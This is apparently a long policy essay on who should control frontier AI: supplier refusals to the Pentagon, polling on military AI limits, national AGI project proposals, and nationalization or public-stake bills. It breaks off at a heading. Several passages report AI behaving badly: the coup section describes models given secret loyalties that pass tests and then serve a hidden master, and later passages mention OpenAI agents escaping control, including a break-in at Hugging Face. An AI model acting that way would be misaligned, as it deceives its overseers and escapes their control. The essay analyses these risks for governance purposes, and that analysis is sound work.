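A supplier's refusal amounts to a veto when the government can't replace the supplier before the deadline. Sam Altman has said that his company should not decide how to answer a nuclear attack, and he is surely right. A missile can cross the world in about half an hour, and nobody can replace a supplier in that time. But a surveillance program runs for years, so a government that loses one supplier has time to find another. The nuclear example gives officials a good reason to forbid suppliers from interrupting urgent operations, but much less reason to demand that every supplier help with everything.

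Suppliers can also jointly create a veto without intending to. Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits. If every frontier lab refused the same use, each would be withholding only its own models, but the government would have to do without the best ones. The government could still use open-weight models for the tasks they can handle.

Patel thinks that within about a year everyone will be able to train a model as good as today's best, and that some vendor will then be willing to help with surveillance. This creates a problem for people who count on companies to protect civil liberties. When there are many suppliers, one company's refusal doesn't threaten democratic government, but it doesn't stop the surveillance for long either. A sole supplier could protect citizens by refusing, but only because it would have a veto over the state.

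Patel supports private development because he expects many competitors. He compares AI to industrialization, which changed the whole economy and eventually produced chemical weapons and aerial bombing. Free societies banned or regulated particular weapons without letting the government requisition any factory it liked. He agrees that it would be unacceptable for a private company to be the only entity able to build robot armies and superhuman hackers. His disagreement with Smith is therefore largely about how many labs will stay close to the most advanced, and whether several would restrain each other or each become a warlord.

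### Lawful orders and policies the public has chosen

The Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses", and those who defended it often equated this with democratic control. But an order is lawful if existing law permits it, while a policy has democratic approval if the public or its representatives have chosen it. Voters may back a policy that violates the Constitution, and a use may be lawful only because no legislature foresaw it.

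Amodei made the second point about surveillance. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and until recently agencies lacked the staff to combine them. AI can now assemble them automatically into a picture of a person's whole life. He argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with the technology.

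Patel estimated what it would cost for a model to process video from America's roughly 100 million surveillance cameras. One frame every ten seconds comes to about 3.2 million frames per camera a year. At 1,000 tokens (the units of data a model processes) per frame and ten cents per million tokens, the total would be a little over $30 billion a year. He assumes that the price of a given level of capability falls tenfold each year, which would bring the total to about $3 million by 2030. The estimate excludes the cost of obtaining the footage, and prices may not keep falling that fast, but even a much slower decline would make cost a weak obstacle.

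A clause that permits every lawful use therefore permits things that nobody voted for. It also lets the government judge, at least initially, what is lawful. Patel cites the National Security Agency, which collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years under a secret court order and a broad reading of the Patriot Act. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that the statute did not authorize this. Before that ruling, a supplier that had agreed to all lawful uses would have had no contractual ground to object, and might not have known about the collection.

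Congress's failure to ban a practice gives neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon a mandate to decide the matter for the country. A company can withhold its own help without such a mandate, but it would need one to stop the government from getting help elsewhere.

Altman's position is harder to classify. In a question session on X, he defended signing the Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic* quotes him calling the supply-chain designation "a very bad decision". He believed that an elected government should outrank unelected companies, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026), but he also pledged that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even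 if it became legal, because it would violate the Constitution. That pledge rests on a private judgment about the law and could remain in place even if the law changed.

Days later Altman told staff that OpenAI does not "get to make operational decisions", according to a source who spoke to ABC for Good Morning America's *OpenAI can't 'make operational decisions' on military's use of tech, CEO says* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that he also hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". Thompson described the arrangement to TBPN as a jailbreak competition with the US government, meaning that officials would keep trying to get past the model's refusals. Altman was counting on OpenAI being hard to replace, which would also bring its refusals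 closer to vetoes.

### What the public said

Wiblin asked whether it was really democratic to deny people the limits they wanted. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,563 adult citizens from 6 to 9 March whether AI companies should be able to restrict military use of their tools or the military should be able to use them however it wants. By Wiblin's account, nearly twice as many people chose restrictions; the survey's margin of error was 3.4 points. YouGov (2026) likewise reports more support than opposition for limits on the military's use of AI tools.

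Other pollsters found much the same:

- ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) gives results from 1,976 adults on 25 February, the day before Amodei's public refusal. Fifty-three percent would let companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and 29 percent would require full military access. On using emergency laws to force a company to comply, 45 percent were opposed and 35 percent in favor.
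- The same survey found a partisan gap, which ITIF (2026) sets out. Fifty-eight percent of Democrats but only 43 percent of Republicans would allow the restrictions.
- Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports that nearly half of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic over Hegseth.

ITIF is a think tank with corporate supporters, and its survey question named two unpopular uses, which probably raised support for the companies. But the results of all three surveys lean in the same direction, so it is hard to claim that Anthropic was defying the public's wishes.

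These results do not settle Luckey's question, because the majority that likes Anthropic's limits did not elect Amodei to set them, and the public did elect the president who rejected them. The results are better evidence that Congress could pass such limits without angering voters.

### Who should write the limits

In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), Daniel Castro, a vice president at ITIF, calls for Congress to set the boundaries of military AI in statute and for the Pentagon to publish detailed rules on human control and auditing. As he sees it, the dispute was an ordinary disagreement between a buyer and a seller until the Pentagon threatened to use emergency powers to win it. He argues that if officials can remove a safeguard by pressing a contractor, everyone will treat it as negotiable.

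Castro would still let companies build safeguards into their models as a backstop, with the Pentagon keeping final authority over lawful use. The Pentagon can have that authority only if officials are able to override the safeguards. If each override left a record for inspectors, misuse would be slower and easier to discover, though a determined administration could still go ahead.

Sanders and Schneier also want Congress to restrict military uses that the public finds unacceptable and to strengthen companies' legal protections in government purchasing. They regard Amodei's stand as mostly posturing, since he had signed with the Pentagon and the surveillance company Palantir knowing what they did. One can accept their remedy without sharing that view of his motives, because a statute would bind the government whichever supplier it used, while the limits in Anthropic's contract stopped constraining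 the Pentagon as soon as it found another supplier.

Ball agrees that legislation is the proper route but calls passing a law "increasingly a joke" in America. People who care about a result therefore look for another way to get it, such as a defense contract. Thompson, who also wants a surveillance law, said on TBPN that people who want Amodei to decide because Congress won't act are giving up on the democratic process and should admit it. That criticism is fair to anyone who wants Amodei to decide for the country, but less fair to someone who only wants him to be free to say no while Congress does nothing.

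Patel worries about the opposite failure, that Congress will give the government too much power over AI. A future despot could stretch vague terms such as "catastrophic risk" or "threats to national security" to cover a model that criticizes tariffs or refuses to help with surveillance. Patel thinks Anthropic's support for extensive regulation is naive. But he also calls for laws against government use of AI for surveillance and censorship. Limits on what officials may do with a model give them no new control over its developer, so Congress could pass the laws Castro and Schneier want without creating the powers Patel fears.

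## Proposals for a single national AI project

Congress could go beyond limiting how officials use AI and fund a single national project to build it. Two proposals for this appeared within a year of when Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted such a project. China was the main reason for both, but only one discussed in detail who would control the resulting AI.

### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The earlier proposal is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). It calls on Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which the report defines as AI that at least equals people in every cognitive domain. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. All twelve members approved the report, which they sent to Congress on 19 November.

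Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give AI-related goods a "DX rating", the higher of the two priority levels in the rules under the Defense Production Act. Suppliers would then have to fill the project's orders before almost anyone else's.

Despite its name, this program looks more like building warships than like the Manhattan Project, in which the government owned the plants and what they produced. The recommendation does not specify who would own the models, where the weights would be or who could order their use. It also has no oversight terms, although the same commissioners wanted the Commerce Department to tell congressional committees about certain export licenses within thirty days. The recommendation does not consider legitimacy.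 If Congress adopted it as written, the labs could keep control of everything they built, so it would not satisfy premise (4), which bars companies from holding decisive military power.

Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February and described the goal as reaching AGI first. It noted that neither the Trump administration nor Congress intended to regulate the industry much. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, criticized the Commission on the day the report came out for calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". Someone could accept this objection to racing and still want the state to control whatever the labs build.

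### Gladstone's superintelligence project

Harris and Harris (2025) go into far more detail in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security, and they spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers, former special forces operators and constitutional lawyers. They wanted to find out what any government-backed project would have to get right, and they didn't settle on one structure.

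If one department oversaw the project, they thought it would probably have to be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nonproliferation. But most of the specialists they asked, including some government officials, doubted that the government could run such a project from day to day. So the labs would build the AI in a public-private partnership, and the government would supervise them, closely watching security, the ability to control the AI, and the integrity of the chain of command.

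Private investors would also pay for much of the project. Large cloud companies were expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending, and the authors doubted that Congress would match that in time. Investors would receive profits from any models the project judged safe to sell. If the labs merged, each lab's share might depend on its market value at the time. The government would pay for the security, control research and oversight that investors have little reason to fund.

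This arrangement separates ownership from command more clearly than Aschenbrenner's does, but it would give the investors a continuing interest in what the project released. The proposal acknowledges the danger of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the officials meant to supervise it.

Most of the paper's 62 pages are about security. One former special forces operator thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could disable a key part of a data center, and the site's security chief said repairs would take at least six months. A simple version of this attack is cheap to prevent, according to the paper. Protecting against everything a hostile state could try would require new buildings and components from trusted suppliers. None of this requires public ownership, since the government could set the standard and let a company build to it.

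### Gladstone's chain of command

Harris and Harris devote only about five pages to the chain of command, but they write that a project that did everything else right would still fail if the people in control used their power to undermine American ideals. They worry that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history, even though nobody chose the appointee with that in mind.

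One proposal follows the nuclear chain of command, where several people have to take part in a launch. The project's designers would decide which actions need independent approval, and from how many people. They would also need a way to detect whether anyone in the chain was acting under duress or foreign influence. Once an AI model became persuasive enough, no member of the team could use it alone.

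The nuclear comparison is limited, as they point out. An officer with a nuclear weapon chooses roughly whether to launch it and where to aim it, whereas somebody typing instructions to a model can ask for almost anything. A system of codes and keys would therefore have to check the content of each request as well as the identity of the person making it. Nobody has much experience doing this when the users include the people who designed the checks.

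They also want overseers to talk directly to the project's researchers. Dozens of people in government and the labs had complained to them that company policy teams filter what officials hear. The project would protect whistleblowers and require staff to report problems. It would need the means to stop development after a serious security breach or if oversight was failing.

These are good proposals, and much more than the Commission offered, but other parts of the plan would weaken them. To prevent leaks, only a small group would know about major decisions. The project would get "no-year" funding, which an agency can keep from one fiscal year to the next, though the plan acknowledges that Congress gives up some of its power over a budget by granting this. Facilities would be built in remote areas, partly because local records and freedom-of-information requests could reveal sensitive details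 about a site. The project would also use private background checks where government security clearances took too long.

### How one project could help someone seize power

The objection that state control concentrates power dates back at least to 1783, when William Pulteney warned about giving the East India Company's patronage to one party. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain what AI would add to this objection in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, a research group that studies how societies could manage the arrival of advanced AI. The report starts from the fact that anyone who seizes a country has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many coups have failed because enough of them refused.

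They describe three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

1. AI systems could replace the people. If machines do most of the fighting and administration, a leader who commands the machines has no need to persuade a general or a tax office. He may also openly have them built to obey him rather than the law.
2. Someone could give the systems a secret loyalty. A model would behave normally in tests and serve its hidden master when the moment came. If AI systems did most of the work of training their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
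3. A small group could have exclusive access to the best models. It could set thousands of copies to work on cyberattacks, propaganda and political strategy, while its opponents had only weaker models or none.

The second mechanism is the most speculative, because nobody has shown that this kind of loyalty could survive both extensive testing and several generations of retraining. The other two require only an automated army or a developer that keeps its best model to itself, and neither depends on a hidden flaw in the model.

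All three dangers apply to a private lab's chief executive as well as to a president. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives reasons to think that merging several labs would make them worse. A single project would have more resources than any of its predecessors. A secret loyalty would be easier to hide, because nobody outside the project would have both the same expertise and an interest in exposing wrongdoing. The project would also lose its strongest incentive to sell its best models, which is the risk that a competitor will sell something better. Everyone else would then have worse AI and be easier to overpower.

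Forethought's last reason is that a single project and the government, otherwise separate centers of power, would come close to merging. The president and senior officials can work closely with only so many companies, so they would be more deeply involved in a single project. The project would also gain access to the state's money, staff and legal powers.

A well-designed project could reduce these risks. For example, Congress could forbid it to lobby or buy media companies, and require it to publish its risk analyses. Forethought thinks such rules would be less robust than competition, because somebody can reverse them, whereas a company that ignores its competitors loses customers. It asks what would stop a project from ignoring the checks once it had enormous power. One could ask the same about a private lab so far ahead of its competitors that it no longer needed customers.

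Forethought's best guess is that centralizing AI development would do more harm than good, but it says the answer is "very unclear" and that no one should be very confident that centralizing would help. A single project would end the race among American labs, but it might also prompt China to centralize and speed up. It would have fewer security systems to attack, but it would be a more tempting target.

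### The checks lost and the checks gained

Aschenbrenner replies to this kind of objection that nobody wants private arsenals to check the state. That is true, but most of the checks a merger removes are not military.

| Check | How it restrains whoever controls the AI | What secrecy does to it in a single state project |
|---|---|---|
| *Lost or weakened by a merger* | | |
| Rival labs | They can recognize and expose misuse, or match the capability | No domestic rival is left; foreign ones remain |
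| Staff who can leave | A walkout deprives a leader of expertise | Staff can resign, but have no competitor to join and must keep the secrets |
| A separate regulator | It does not answer for the project's success | The owner mostly inspects itself |
| Suppliers who can refuse | The government has to change its terms or go elsewhere | Priority orders remove much of this freedom |
| Public view of capabilities | Outsiders can test what a company sells | They see only what the project releases |
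| *Gained or strengthened by a merger* | | |
| Elections | Voters can remove the project's political head | Voters judge a leader without knowing what he did |
| Congressional oversight | Committees can question officials and refuse money | A few members may know, often without expert help |
| Inspectors general | They can read internal records and report abuse | They can work in secret, if the president leaves them in place |
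| Oaths | Staff owe loyalty to the Constitution | The duty survives, but only human staff can swear it |
| Security clearance | Vetting excludes some spies and compromised people | It survives, under the executive's control |

The labs already weaken some of the checks in the upper half. They keep their best methods secret, and California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents far more often than the public knew. But when OpenAI's staff threatened to walk out in 2023, the threat worked because Microsoft was ready to hire them. After a merger, an engineer who objected to an order could still quit, but her skills would be worth much less elsewhere.

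Some of the checks in the lower half already exist. Voters choose the people who regulate private labs, and congressional committees can summon the labs' executives. Public ownership would add legitimacy by making elected officials directly responsible for the project. They could no longer blame a company, as they could when officials and SpaceX blamed each other over Ukraine's satellite service.

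But that responsibility depends on somebody finding out. In June 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war contracts, asked Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, about a huge plant under construction in Washington State, which was the Manhattan Project's plutonium works at Hanford. Stimson told him that it was part of an important secret, and Truman agreed to leave it alone. In early 1944 Stimson told a few leaders of the House about the bomb because he needed more money, and they got the funding through Congress without an open debate. That November Americans reelected Franklin Roosevelt without knowing that he was building an atomic bomb.

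A superintelligence project could not be hidden as completely, since everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that its energy use would expose it. Congress and the voters would know that the project existed, but they might not know what its models could do or what officials had asked them to do, which are the facts that would reveal a planned seizure of power.

Inspectors general are better suited to secret programs because they have security clearances and work inside the agencies. But the president can dismiss them. President Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025, including the Energy Department's. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate anyone.

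Security clearance is the safeguard that works best in a secret project, because it is designed to protect secrets. But it mainly restrains the staff, and the executive branch decides who gets it. A president who wanted obedient staff could use the same power that keeps out spies to keep out the engineers most likely to object.

The checks that a merger would add depend heavily on the cooperation of the president, who is one of the people they have to restrain. The president cannot dismiss judges or members of Congress, but the courts and Congress need information that the project would control. The checks that a merger would remove are cruder and were not designed for this purpose, but no single official can disable all of them.

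### One project or four

Simple arithmetic shows why people who share these worries can still disagree about the number of projects. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each project has a 10 percent chance that somebody will misuse it to try to seize power.

If one project has a 10 percent risk of misuse, then with four independent projects that each have the same risk, there is about a 34 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁴) that somebody misuses at least one. The chance that people misuse all four is 0.01 percent (0.1⁴).

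The four projects might not be independent. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that something, such as a president who can pressure every lab, corrupts all four together, and that each project has enough separate risk to keep its total risk at 10 percent.

| Chance that somebody misuses | One project | Four independent projects | Four with a shared 5 percent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10% | 34% | 23% |
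| At least two | Not applicable | 5% | 6% |
| All of them | 10% | 0.01% | 5% |

If one misused project can defeat the others and the government, the top row applies, and a single project is safer. The risk from each of the four projects would have to be only about 2.6 percent for their combined risk to fall to 10 percent. If one project that is not misused can stop the rest, the bottom row applies, and four projects are far safer as long as their risks are independent. The shared risk makes it about 500 times more likely that all four are misused, but that is still half the risk from a single project.

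Whether one project can win alone depends mostly on how far ahead it is. If a lab leads by a few weeks, its rivals can probably find and repair the damage it does, but they may not be able to if it leads by a year while AI is rapidly improving AI. The chance of success also depends on who misuses the project. A chief executive would have to overcome the other labs and a government that still had its army, police and courts. A president who misused a national project would already command the army and police, so even if the chance of an attempt were the same 10 percent, the attempt would probably be more likely to succeed.

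The labs' independence from one another looks doubtful in practice. They use similar methods, hire from one another and mostly depend on the same few makers of advanced chips. They are also subject to the same government. When the Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" of their models, Anthropic's refusal was the exception. If four labs all gave a president whatever he asked for, they would offer little more protection against him than a single lab would.

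The strongest argument for fewer projects is the risk of accidents. If a single AI system that escaped human control could cause a catastrophe, three safe labs would not necessarily make up for one careless one. Each additional lab would add another chance of such an accident, and competition might lead all of them to rush. Forethought partly accepts this argument. It puts the risk of disaster from AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend below 10 percent, but says that people who think the risk is higher could reasonably weigh the dangers differently.

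### Several projects under common rules

Forethought thinks that getting a good version of either arrangement, one project or several, matters more than which of the two is chosen. As one option, it suggests keeping several labs but requiring a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable model. That would reduce the pressure to race without giving the central body a model of its own.

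It also suggests limiting how far ahead the leader can get. The leading lab could be required to offer others cheap use of models close to its best, and to sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. The lab would still lead, but its competitors could follow fairly closely.

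This would also help with the legitimacy argument. If each of four labs could stop the others, none would have decisive power, and premise (4) would be satisfied without nationalizing any of them, provided the government could also defend itself against all four acting together. But selling weights to more companies gives thieves more places to steal them from, and for some capabilities, such as designing a pathogen, a rival having the same model offers little defense.

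### Splitting command

Another option is to have a single project but divide the work between it and private companies. In Forethought's version, the project would do only safety testing and pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Private companies would receive models nearly as capable as the project's best, adapt them and sell them. Outsiders would keep some ability to judge what the project had built. But the project would still have the most capable model, and the companies would depend on the project for the next model.

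Command can also be split among several people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that no single official control enough military AI to stage a coup, that armed forces buy systems from several suppliers, and that developers train those systems to refuse illegal orders. Harris and Harris's rule that several people must approve a major decision has a similar purpose. If two officials each independently have a 10 percent chance of going along with a plot, requiring both to approve it would reduce the chance of approval to 1 percent. But the second approval adds very little if the president can keep replacing officials until he finds willing ones. The second approver would therefore have to be someone he can't remove, such as a judge or an officer whom only Congress can dismiss. The Supreme Court might not allow Congress to protect an executive official in that way.

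### Sharing the project with other countries

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers joint development of AGI by several governments. Forethought published the papers in January as unfinished work it did not plan to continue. One of them, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a plain-English draft of a treaty. Its author tentatively thinks such a project is feasible and desirable, but expects many of the details to be wrong.

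An international project could give people outside the United States some say over superintelligence, whereas Indians under British rule never had a say over the British Parliament. In an interview about the series, Forethought's Rose Hadshar discussed whether the first developer of AGI could become a de facto world government. She compared control by the United Nations, one government, private companies and a coalition of states.

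One model she considered is Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. It treated a strategic technology as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon. Countries' votes depended on their investment, and the American share started at about 61 percent. Under the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40 percent of the board's votes. The United States was represented by Comsat, a private company, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Intelsat therefore combined foreign votes, private capital and some public control, but its satellites could not have been used to overthrow a government.

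A coalition of allies is much more likely than a project that includes China. Harris and Harris spoke to no national security professional who took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They attribute this to a lack of trust, citing Russia's violations of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and China's nuclear buildup. They think the United States would need a way to verify any agreement, perhaps through tamper-proof monitoring built into AI chips, but they say such monitoring is years away.

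Even among allies, votes would not be enough if all the servers were in the United States. A president who ignored the treaty could keep using the model, much as the Pentagon could have ignored the limits in Anthropic's contract once it had a copy of Claude. The members could encrypt the weights and divide the key, so that nobody could start the model unless several countries agreed. But ordinary computers have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controlled the building could then copy them.

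## Nationalization and public shares in the Washington debate of 2025 and 2026

Congress has not funded a unified national AI project. In 2025 and 2026, politicians in Washington argued mostly about smaller steps, such as giving the public shares in the labs, although several prominent people warned that nationalization was coming. Many of them used some version of the legitimacy argument, but in support of very different goals.

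### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. One of the program's eight tasks would be to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The word "nationalization" appears nowhere else in the bill. The department would only propose these options, and nationalizing a company would presumably require another law.

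Most of the bill concerns a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. Developers of these models would have to take part and, on request, give the secretary of energy their code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day and could not release its model. The secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

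The clause on weights would change more than the one on nationalization, because a government that has a copy of a model can run it. But the secretary could ask for the weights only to carry out the testing program, and a lab that cooperated could release its model whatever the testers found.

The bill defines loss of control broadly enough to include a system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. That definition would have covered OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which fell outside California's law, but the bill would not have required OpenAI to report it.

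Hawley and Blumenthal's stated reasons for the bill are national security, public safety, competition, civil liberties and jobs. They did not base it on the legitimacy argument. The bill is meant to give Congress evidence for later decisions. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

### Warnings from the industry

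In March 2026 Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military, told a technology summit that nationalization was coming if Silicon Valley took everyone's white-collar jobs and refused to help the military. Futurism reports that Elon Musk, who controls xAI, called this a "good point".

Karp's warning resembles Ben Thompson's prediction that the state will crush a company that rivals it, but Karp suggested that labs could avoid this by working with the Pentagon. This may be sound political advice, but following it would not make a lab more legitimate. Karp also has an interest in the matter, since his own company already works with the Pentagon.

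David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, made a related jibe in June that labs invite nationalization by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. This is awkward for Dario Amodei, who had compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anyone who makes that comparison should at least explain why a private company may keep control of the technology. But the jibe is about consistency and gives no reason to think the comparison is true.

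Sam Altman went further than either of them. Futurism quotes him as saying he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. The remark fits his view that an elected government should outrank companies, but he did not propose handing anything over to the government.

Kevin Roose, co-host of the podcast *Hard Fork*, worried that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was an early "dress rehearsal" for nationalization. The threat to use the Defense Production Act somewhat fit that description, but the government then excluded Anthropic, which was closer to the opposite of taking it over.

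### Ackerman's case for seizure

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the American left to get comfortable with taking industries away from their owners. When he argued for nationalizing the AI companies in a column for the news site Zeteo, many readers thought he was proposing a bailout. One noted that France had paid heavily for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, replied that oligarchs with "a weapon of mass destruction" should get nothing for it. He calls this a "sovereignty question" and thinks the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies.

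Ackerman calls the labs' leaders con men posing as Oppenheimers, and he doesn't trust them to control a technology that their own researchers say could kill everyone. In September Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10 percent. Ackerman also complains about scrutiny, saying that outsiders have to wonder whether the labs are building an extinction machine, committing fraud, or both.

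If the frightening forecasts are sales talk, the labs do not have a weapon of mass destruction, and the first premise of the sovereignty argument is false. Ackerman could reply that the public should not have to guess whether the forecasts are true. That is a good reply, but it more directly supports inspecting the labs than seizing them.

He also attacks an Anthropic-backed draft bill that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion in damage. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people. That is unfair, because smaller harms would remain subject to ordinary criminal and liability law.

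The legal route he suggests would probably fail, since the Defense Production Act no longer lets the president requisition property and the Constitution requires compensation. Seizure would also have put the models under the Trump administration's control, at least until January 2029. Someone who thinks the labs are already too close to the security agencies would need to explain how seizure would have made ordinary people safer.

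### Thierer's reply

Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes every version of public ownership. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, published it. Thierer distinguishes "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns the companies outright, from "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He thinks both rest on the premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets.

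He argues that markets reveal which ideas work, because companies keep trying new ones and most of them fail. If the government were a part-owner, officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support, and politics would replace this trial and error. He also fears for free speech. He prefers taxes and regulations that apply to everyone over government part-ownership.

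The argument about innovation is a good reason for the government not to own an ordinary industry, but it does not answer the legitimacy argument, which is about the power to coerce. Few people would accept a private nuclear arsenal even if competition had improved the warheads. Thierer is more persuasive about remedies, because general regulation might keep decisive power out of companies' hands with fewer drawbacks than public ownership. If it did, premise (5) would be false. His worry about speech is also stronger than the one about efficiency, since a government that owned the models people use to get information would have a new way to influence what they believe.

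### Half the stock

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont made the largest ownership proposal. In an opinion piece that his office posted as *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he objected to letting "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" dictate the future of AI. He published the text of his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026, according to Thomson Reuters. The Next Web (2026) noted that the proposal went further than anything from Silicon Valley or the White House.

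The largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50 percent tax in stock. The shares would go into a public fund that Sanders values at about $7 trillion. According to Newsday, the president would nominate seven commissioners to manage the fund, and the Senate would confirm them. The commissioners would vote the shares, and the public's representatives would hold half the seats on each company's board.

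Sanders estimates that an annual payout of 5 percent would give each American more than $1,000. That is correct for a $7 trillion fund, which would pay out $350 billion a year to roughly 340 million people. But a fund of that size implies that the taxed businesses are worth about $14 trillion. In Daily Maverick, the columnist Steven Boykey Sidley put the combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX at nearly $4 trillion. Sanders must therefore also be counting the AI businesses of much larger companies. CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* explains that his bill would require such companies to separate their AI businesses so that only those businesses were taxed.

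The proposal would shift real control to the commission, which would hold half the votes and half the board seats. It could block a decision but not impose one against united opposition. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from his office, similarly describes the power as blocking harmful decisions and pushing for better ones. Fortune (2026) also describes it as a power to block. The labs would still build the models and keep the weights on their servers. If an executive ignored a vote against releasing a model, the commission would need a court or the police to stop the release.

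The same stake would give the public less influence at some companies than at others. At Anthropic, the founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of the general stockholder vote, so half of the ordinary shares would give the public only about a quarter of the votes unless the law also changed the founders' rights. The board seats would give the public more influence there than the shares would.

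The two aims of the fund also conflict. Fast-growing companies often pay no dividends, so the commission might have to sell shares to send people money, and each sale would reduce its voting power. If it sold 5 percent of its holding every year, its 50 percent stake would fall to about 30 percent after ten years (50 × 0.95¹⁰), and other shareholders could outvote it more easily.

Sanders says that the labs' decisions would become "accountable to the public, which we do not have right now". This is the legitimacy argument in its normative sense, and he applies it to every large AI company, whatever its relations with the Pentagon. But his commission would have its own veto over military contracts. If its members on Anthropic's board blocked the sale of a model to the Pentagon, the Pentagon would still lack the model, even though Pete Hegseth could no longer complain that "unelected tech executives"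 had withheld it.

### Five percent of OpenAI

President Trump proposed something much smaller. In early June he told reporters aboard Air Force One that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and that the taxpayer should be "essentially a partner", according to Daily Maverick. The government had set a precedent in 2025 by taking about 10 percent of Intel. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5 percent stake. At the company's March valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each American.

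A 5 percent stake would give the government almost no say over OpenAI. Microsoft owns about 27 percent and still cannot choose the board, because the OpenAI Foundation has a special right to appoint the directors. The government's stake would not change that, even if the shares carried votes. If they carried none, the government would have only a claim on part of the company's value. Under the same leadership, OpenAI would still build the models, keep the weights, write its usage restrictions and decide who got access.

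Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks a small stake could still help with what he calls the companies' legitimacy crisis. He means legitimacy in the descriptive sense. Citizens may resent the labs less if they share in the profits. This could well happen, but being less resented would not give an executive any more right to decisive military power.

Kalash himself calls such a stake "political insurance" for the companies, because a government that profits from a lab may hesitate to sue it or break it up. He therefore wants an independent fund to hold the shares, with its votes limited or suspended, and he wants the labs to remain subject to liability and antitrust law. Those rules would protect the labs from political interference, but they would also leave the labs' executives in command, since a more passive public stake can do less to restrain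 them.

Sidley describes a middle position from the technology podcast *Moonshots*, whose panelists usually dislike government interference. They rejected Sanders's 50 percent stake but could imagine one of 5 to 10 percent as a condition of doing business in the United States. Sidley's own argument is that public money paid for much of the early research, so it is fair for the public to own some of the result. That is a reason to share the income, and it would apply equally to a profitable drug that threatened nobody.

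Mike Masnick was much more hostile in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), accusing Trump's supporters of calling Democrats socialists while the president nationalized parts of the AI industry. He also asked how the money would reach the public, and who would bear the loss if AI shares crashed. These are fair questions about a plan that had few published details. But he exaggerates when he calls Trump's demand for equity far worse than anything any Democrat has proposed. Three weeks earlier Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, had asked for ten times as much equity.

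Masnick suspects that OpenAI offered the shares so that Trump would not attack it. If he is right, the president could influence the company without owning any of it, by threatening its contracts or by threatening it with investigations or new rules. Congress would find this influence hard to supervise because nobody has to record it.

### The White House accord

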